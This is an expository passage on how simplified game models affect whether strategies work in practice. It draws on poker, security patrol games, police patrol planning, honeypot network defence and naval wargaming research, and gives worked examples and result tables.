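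In these tests, the groups that were easiest to describe also produced the best strategies, because a card's rank captures nearly everything that matters in such simple games. But even if every group is as plain as "the top sixteen cards", the strategy is still a set of frequencies for each one. The reason for those frequencies depends on what the player does with the other groups, as with the 75 per cent bluffs in the ten-card game.

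## Whether the strategies can be used in practice

A person can understand a strategy and still be unable to use it. For example, a poker player may follow a solver's explanation of a strategy that depends on numbers nobody can calculate at the table. Operational relevance is the extent to which someone can carry out a strategy, and the strategy retains its value, in the situation the analyst modelled.

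### Four tests

A strategy is useful outside its model only if it passes four tests:

1. The person or machine using it can observe its categories. A plan to service machines "when their bearings are 80 per cent worn" fails if the crew can see only whether a machine is running.
2. They can carry out its actions. A patrol plan fails if it moves a guard every ten minutes between gates that are half an hour apart.
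3. They can answer moves that the model left out. A plan for guarding two gates fails if an intruder climbs the fence and the guard has no instructions for that.
4. A strategy that does better in the model also does better in the world. A police plan that maximises arrests fails if officers let burglaries happen in order to catch the burglars.

Abstraction can make the first test easier or harder to pass. A person can count the broken machines in a factory, but needs a computer to work out which of several thousand buckets a poker hand belongs to.

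Poker programs pass all four tests in their own setting. They have access to their own cards, can make any legal bet, and play for the same chips that the model uses as payoffs. They can also respond to a bet missing from the reduced model by solving a new small game, but only because the rules of poker define every legal bet. The fence-climber's move is missing from the full model too, so re-solving would not produce a response to it.

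### Three kinds of error

A strategy can fall short because the solver stopped early (solving error), because the analyst merged situations or dropped moves (abstraction error), or because the original model was wrong about the world (modelling error).

Suppose a guard can watch one of two gates. Each day an attacker tries one gate and gets in if the guard is at the other. Gate 2 is locked on half of all days, and both sides know when. The guard should stand at gate 1 when gate 2 is locked and choose a gate at random on other days. The attacker then gets in on 25 per cent of days.

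A solver that stops early might put the guard at gate 1 on 55 per cent of ordinary days. The attacker can then always try gate 2 on ordinary days, which raises the overall rate to 27.5 per cent.

An analyst who merges the two kinds of day gets a model in which gate 2 is locked with probability one half. In that model's solution, the guard stands at gate 1 two-thirds of the time, and the model predicts break-ins on a third of days. But the attacker knows which kind of day it is. Trying gate 2 on ordinary days works two-thirds of the time, and trying gate 1 on days when gate 2 is locked works a third of the time, so break-ins actually happen on half of days.

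If the analyst merges nothing and solves the model exactly, but the attacker can see where the guard is standing, the attacker gets in on every ordinary day and the rate is again 50 per cent.

| Mistake | Exploitability, in percentage points | Real break-in rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25% |
| Solving error | 2.5 | 27.5% |
| Abstraction error | 25 | 50% |
| Modelling error | 0 | 50% |

Exploitability compares a strategy with equilibrium play in the ground game, so it covers solving and abstraction error but not errors in the ground-game model itself. The general error bounds for lifted strategies don't cover those model errors either.

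Security tools have had a similar problem. *Adversarial patrolling games* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012) describes the models behind patrol-planning tools for the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the US Coast Guard. These models assume that the attacker knows how likely the defender is to cover each target, but not the timing of the patrols. The paper points out that in many real situations the attacker can see where the defender is and work out where the defender may go next.

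### An exact answer or a realistic model

An analyst with limited computing power can solve a simple model exactly or a richer one approximately. The simple model has little solving or abstraction error, but may leave out something important, such as an attacker who watches the defender. The richer model includes more of the situation, but the analyst may have to merge so much of it that nobody can measure the resulting loss.

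The simple model's exploitability is usually known and close to zero, but this is a poor reason to prefer it, because the figure leaves out the error that the richer model was meant to reduce. A nearly exact solution was enough for Bowling and colleagues in limit hold'em because they modelled the rules people play by.

A useful compromise is to solve the simple model and test its strategy in the richer one. Once the defender's strategy is fixed, only the attacker has decisions to make, so finding the attacker's best response is usually much easier than solving the game. In the gate example, this test would show a break-in rate of 50 per cent instead of 25. It would not reveal a mistake that both models share.

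### Patrolling a map

Basilico and Gatti (2011), in *Automated Abstractions for Patrolling Security Games*, model a patroller who moves along the edges of a graph, one step per turn, and an intruder who learns the patroller's strategy by watching and then chooses when and where to enter. Breaking into a target takes a fixed number of turns, and the patroller catches the intruder by reaching the target in that time.

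This model is hard to solve, so earlier work restricted the patroller to rules that depend only on the current location. Basilico and Gatti reduce the map by removing locations along corridors. If the only way from location 4 to location 7 is through location 6, they replace the separate steps with a single action, "walk from 4 to 7", so the patroller cannot turn back halfway.

A guard can easily carry out such an action, but it makes the patrol more predictable. When the patroller steps from 4 into 6, the intruder knows that the patroller must go on to 7 and cannot be back at 4 for three turns. A break-in at 4 that takes two turns is then certain to succeed. Basilico and Gatti rule out any abstraction that leaves a target open in this way. They call an abstraction lossless if it also meets stricter conditions, and they argue that the patroller then does at least as well as before. Other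 permitted abstractions may lose value.

In tests on 100 maps with about 50 locations each, where 5 to 30 per cent of the locations were targets, the best lossless setting roughly doubled the patroller's average result compared with no abstraction. The most thorough lossless reduction cut computing time by about 25 per cent. Lossy reductions cut it by up to 95 per cent and let the solver finish every map within 30 minutes, but the coarser ones gave worse patrols than no abstraction.

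The smaller model gave a better strategy because the comparison strategy, which was an exact solution without abstraction, could not use memory. This restriction oversimplified the problem by excluding the lifted strategy, in which a patroller walking from 4 to 7 has to remember, at location 6, which way they were going.

These results come from the model's own payoffs. Basilico and Gatti did not test the patrols with real guards or intruders.

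### Police patrols

Zhang, Bucarey and colleagues (2016), in *Using Abstractions to Solve Opportunistic Crime Security Games at Scale*, used police records to learn how criminals respond to patrols. An earlier method did the same but could not finish within an hour for 20 areas. Zhang and colleagues merged areas, learned and planned at the coarse level, and then worked out the details within each group. Their method took less than five minutes for 20 areas and predicted crime about as accurately.

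They merged areas with similar crime rates, comparing the rates in shifts with and without police. Suppose two areas each have 2 crimes per shift without police, but with police the first has 0.5 and the second has 1.5. The difference between them is |2 − 2| + |0.5 − 1.5| = 1. Comparing only the rates without police would merge the two areas and hide that officers prevent more crime in the first.

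To suit the officers, each group also had to be connected and compact, and could not cross a barrier such as a highway. These conditions help a plan pass the second test, though they may force the analyst to merge areas that are less alike.

The available data limited how fine the categories could be. On and around the University of Southern California campus, the police wanted recommendations for 25 areas but recorded their patrols only by five larger areas. Zhang and colleagues estimated how criminals behave in the smaller areas from the patterns in the larger ones. In Nashville, where patrol cars had GPS records, they divided 526 square miles into 900 areas and used five levels of merging. The computation took less than an hour.

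Zhang and colleagues project that their patrols would reduce crime significantly in both places, but this is weak evidence about the fourth test because they used the learned model of criminals both to choose the patrols and to predict the results. The model's estimate for the existing patrols was close to the number of crimes that occurred, which shows that it fits the situation it learned from. But it may be wrong about how criminals would respond to patrols that the police have never tried.

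### Defending a computer network

*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) measured how much is lost by summarising what a defender knows. In its game, an attacker who controls one computer tries to reach a target computer through the network. At each stage the defender places a honeypot, a decoy that detects intruders, on one connection. The attacker incurs a larger penalty than usual for crossing that connection and may then change route. The attacker sees everything except the defender's next move, while the defender does not know which computers the attacker controls.

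A full description of the defender's uncertainty needs a probability for every possible set of infected computers. With 17 computers, there are up to 32,769 such sets. Horák and colleagues keep only the probability that each computer is infected, which is 17 numbers. This summary omits how the infections are correlated. For example, if two computers are each infected with probability one half, the summary is the same whether they are always infected together or never both infected at once.

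The solver allows for this by letting the attacker choose, among all the detailed beliefs that fit the 17 numbers, the one that is worst for the defender. Horák and colleagues prove that the summarised game therefore never overstates what the defender can achieve, whereas poker abstractions that restrict the opponent can.

The researchers generated 100 random networks of each size from 5 to 10 computers and compared the result with a bound from the unsummarised game. The largest gap for any size was between 0.5 and 1.0 per cent. This includes some solving error, so the loss from summarising may be smaller. With 11 computers, the original method ran out of memory on half of the networks. The summarised version handled 17 computers with less than a gigabyte of memory, but the researchers could not measure its loss on networks that the original method could not solve.

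The 1 per cent figure is good evidence about the summary but does not measure modelling error. A real defender would need to know what each connection costs an attacker and whether a honeypot always detects a crossing. Real networks are also much larger than 17 computers.

### When both sides simplify

In all of these cases, one analyst simplifies the game for both sides. In practice, the other side may use its own simplified model. *Selecting Robust Strategies Based on Abstracted Game Models* (Veliz and Kiekintveld, 2015) gives an example in which two players each have four actions. Each player uses a different method to reduce the game to two actions per player, and each reduced game has one clear solution. When they play those solutions against each other in the original game, both get −10, the worst payoff available.

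A simpler example is two rescue teams that need to choose the same meeting point out of four. If one team's model keeps only the north and east points and the other's keeps only the south and west, the teams will never meet, even if each solves its model perfectly.

Veliz and Kiekintveld ran round-robin tournaments with 18 players on more than 300 games. The players chose strategies by methods including Nash equilibrium, maximising the worst-case payoff, maximising the players' total payoff, and models of how people reason. There were four levels of abstraction, including none. One abstraction method kept the actions that do best against a random opponent, and another grouped actions with similar payoffs.

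Equilibrium strategies performed well in zero-sum games but not in other games, where a player's equilibrium payoff usually depends on the opponent playing the matching strategy. Keeping only the best actions sometimes gave players higher payoffs than using no abstraction. This may be because two players who use this method get the same small game, which makes it easier to coordinate.

The published summary includes no scores, so the size of these effects is unclear. They are still a reason to be careful about applying methods developed for poker to negotiation or alliance planning, where players share some interests.

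### Combat simulations

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have applied state aggregation to simulated battles. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black and Darken (2024) describe a hierarchy in which a commander sees a very coarse map, managers see a less coarse one, and individual units see their surroundings in detail. They take the idea from military planning, where higher levels work with less detail. They eventually aim to build an AI adviser for planners.

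The simulation, Atlatl, is a turn-based game on a board of hexagons. Destroying an enemy unit is worth 100 points and holding a city is worth 24 points per turn, so holding a city for five turns is worth more than destroying a unit.

In *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, Black and Darken (2024) tested the unit's view separately. Each unit sees the two rings of hexagons around it exactly. The program divides the rest of the board into 24 directions and adds up what lies in each, giving less weight to distant things. This summary is the same size on any board, but it can be ambiguous. For example, two half-strength units look the same as one full-strength unit in the same direction and at the same distance.

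They trained programs with this local view and with the full map for 10 million steps, then played 100,000 games on each board size against an opponent that always followed a fixed set of rules. The last column shows the score when both players followed those rules.

| Board | Local view | Full map | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 181 | 32 | 50 |
| 5 × 5 | 225 | −489 | 124 |
| 6 × 6 | 88 | −654 | 125 |
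| 9 × 9 | −491 | −1,039 | 133 |
| 12 × 12 | −909 | −1,307 | 129 |

The local view was better than the full map at every size, although it contains less information. Black and Darken suggest that learning is easier when the unit is always at the centre of its own map. Both programs had the same limited training, so the local view might not be better with unlimited training. The fixed rules beat both programs at sizes of 6 × 6 and above.

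Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, tested the full hierarchy on 20 × 20 boards with 9 to 27 units on each side. Over 10,000 games it averaged −949 points, while the fixed rules averaged 94. The best three-level version, which used fixed rules at every level and gave priority to cities, averaged −9. The experiment does not show how much of the loss came from the coarse maps, because the hierarchy also changed how the program learned and which part of it made each decision. Black suggests that the levels may have worked against one another, and notes that they were tuned separately.

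All these figures are game scores against one scripted opponent, not judgements by planners, and a high score would not settle whether a strategy passes the fourth test. Black concludes from the success of the city-first rules that a simulation's scoring has to match the behaviour its designers want. A strategy can also look reasonable and score badly. Black found that replays of the commander programs showed sensible choices, although their average scores were well below zero.

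### How much detail a wargame needs

In a wargame, people make the decisions and the model calculates the consequences. The game is useful if the players learn something about the real situation, so designers judge aggregation differently than solver builders do.

Perla and Markowitz (2009), in *Wargaming Strategic Linkage*, interviewed wargame designers for the US Naval War College and concluded that unnecessary detail takes extra time and makes it harder for players to see why things happened. In one board game with hundreds of pieces, each move took about four hours instead of the one hour the designers expected.

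Perla and Markowitz propose choosing the level of detail so that the model represents events no more than one level below the lowest-ranking player. If the players lead air strikes, the model should work out what happens to groups of aircraft, not to individual pilots. One designer resolved the air attacks at the Battle of Midway in this way, moving each strike group through ten steps and calculating the survivors at each. The players still decided how to use their forces, but a large battle took much less time.

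The rule resembles lossless abstraction in dropping distinctions that no player's decision depends on. It can fail in the same way when the analyst drops one that matters. Perla and Markowitz give the example of a side whose plan relies on better sensors. If the model is too coarse to show that advantage, the players get the wrong information and cannot make realistic decisions. They also describe large naval games in 2000 and 2001 that represented one side's forces and sensors in more detail than the other's, which left the less detailed side without information it would really have had.

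Jeremy Sepinsky, the lead wargame designer at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, goes further in *Is It a Wargame?* (2021) and denies that adding detail is the key to a better game. Some of the most thorough games Sepinsky took part in had little lasting effect on the organisations that paid for them, while some hasty ones changed how people thought about their plans. Sepinsky still limits simplification by requiring designers to tell sponsors what they left out, so that sponsors can object if they care about it.

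More recently, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), of the Naval War College's wargaming department, argued similarly against using computer models to decide the outcomes of games in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*. They argue that data on future wars is incomplete, so a detailed model gives a false sense of precision, and that players may learn to beat the model instead of a thinking opponent. They add that people tend to accept a computer's ruling, whereas they can question an expert's. They support running simulations of likely engagements beforehand, to give experts a range of probable outcomes to draw on.

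These views rest on long experience, but none of the three works compares coarse and detailed versions of the same game. Human judgement can also hide what a model gets right. Before the Battle of Midway, Japanese officers played through their plan in a war game. A surprise air attack sank two of their four carriers, a result decided by rolling dice and consulting a table. The game's director reduced the loss to one carrier and later returned it to play. In the real battle, a surprise attack by American aircraft devastated the Japanese fleet.
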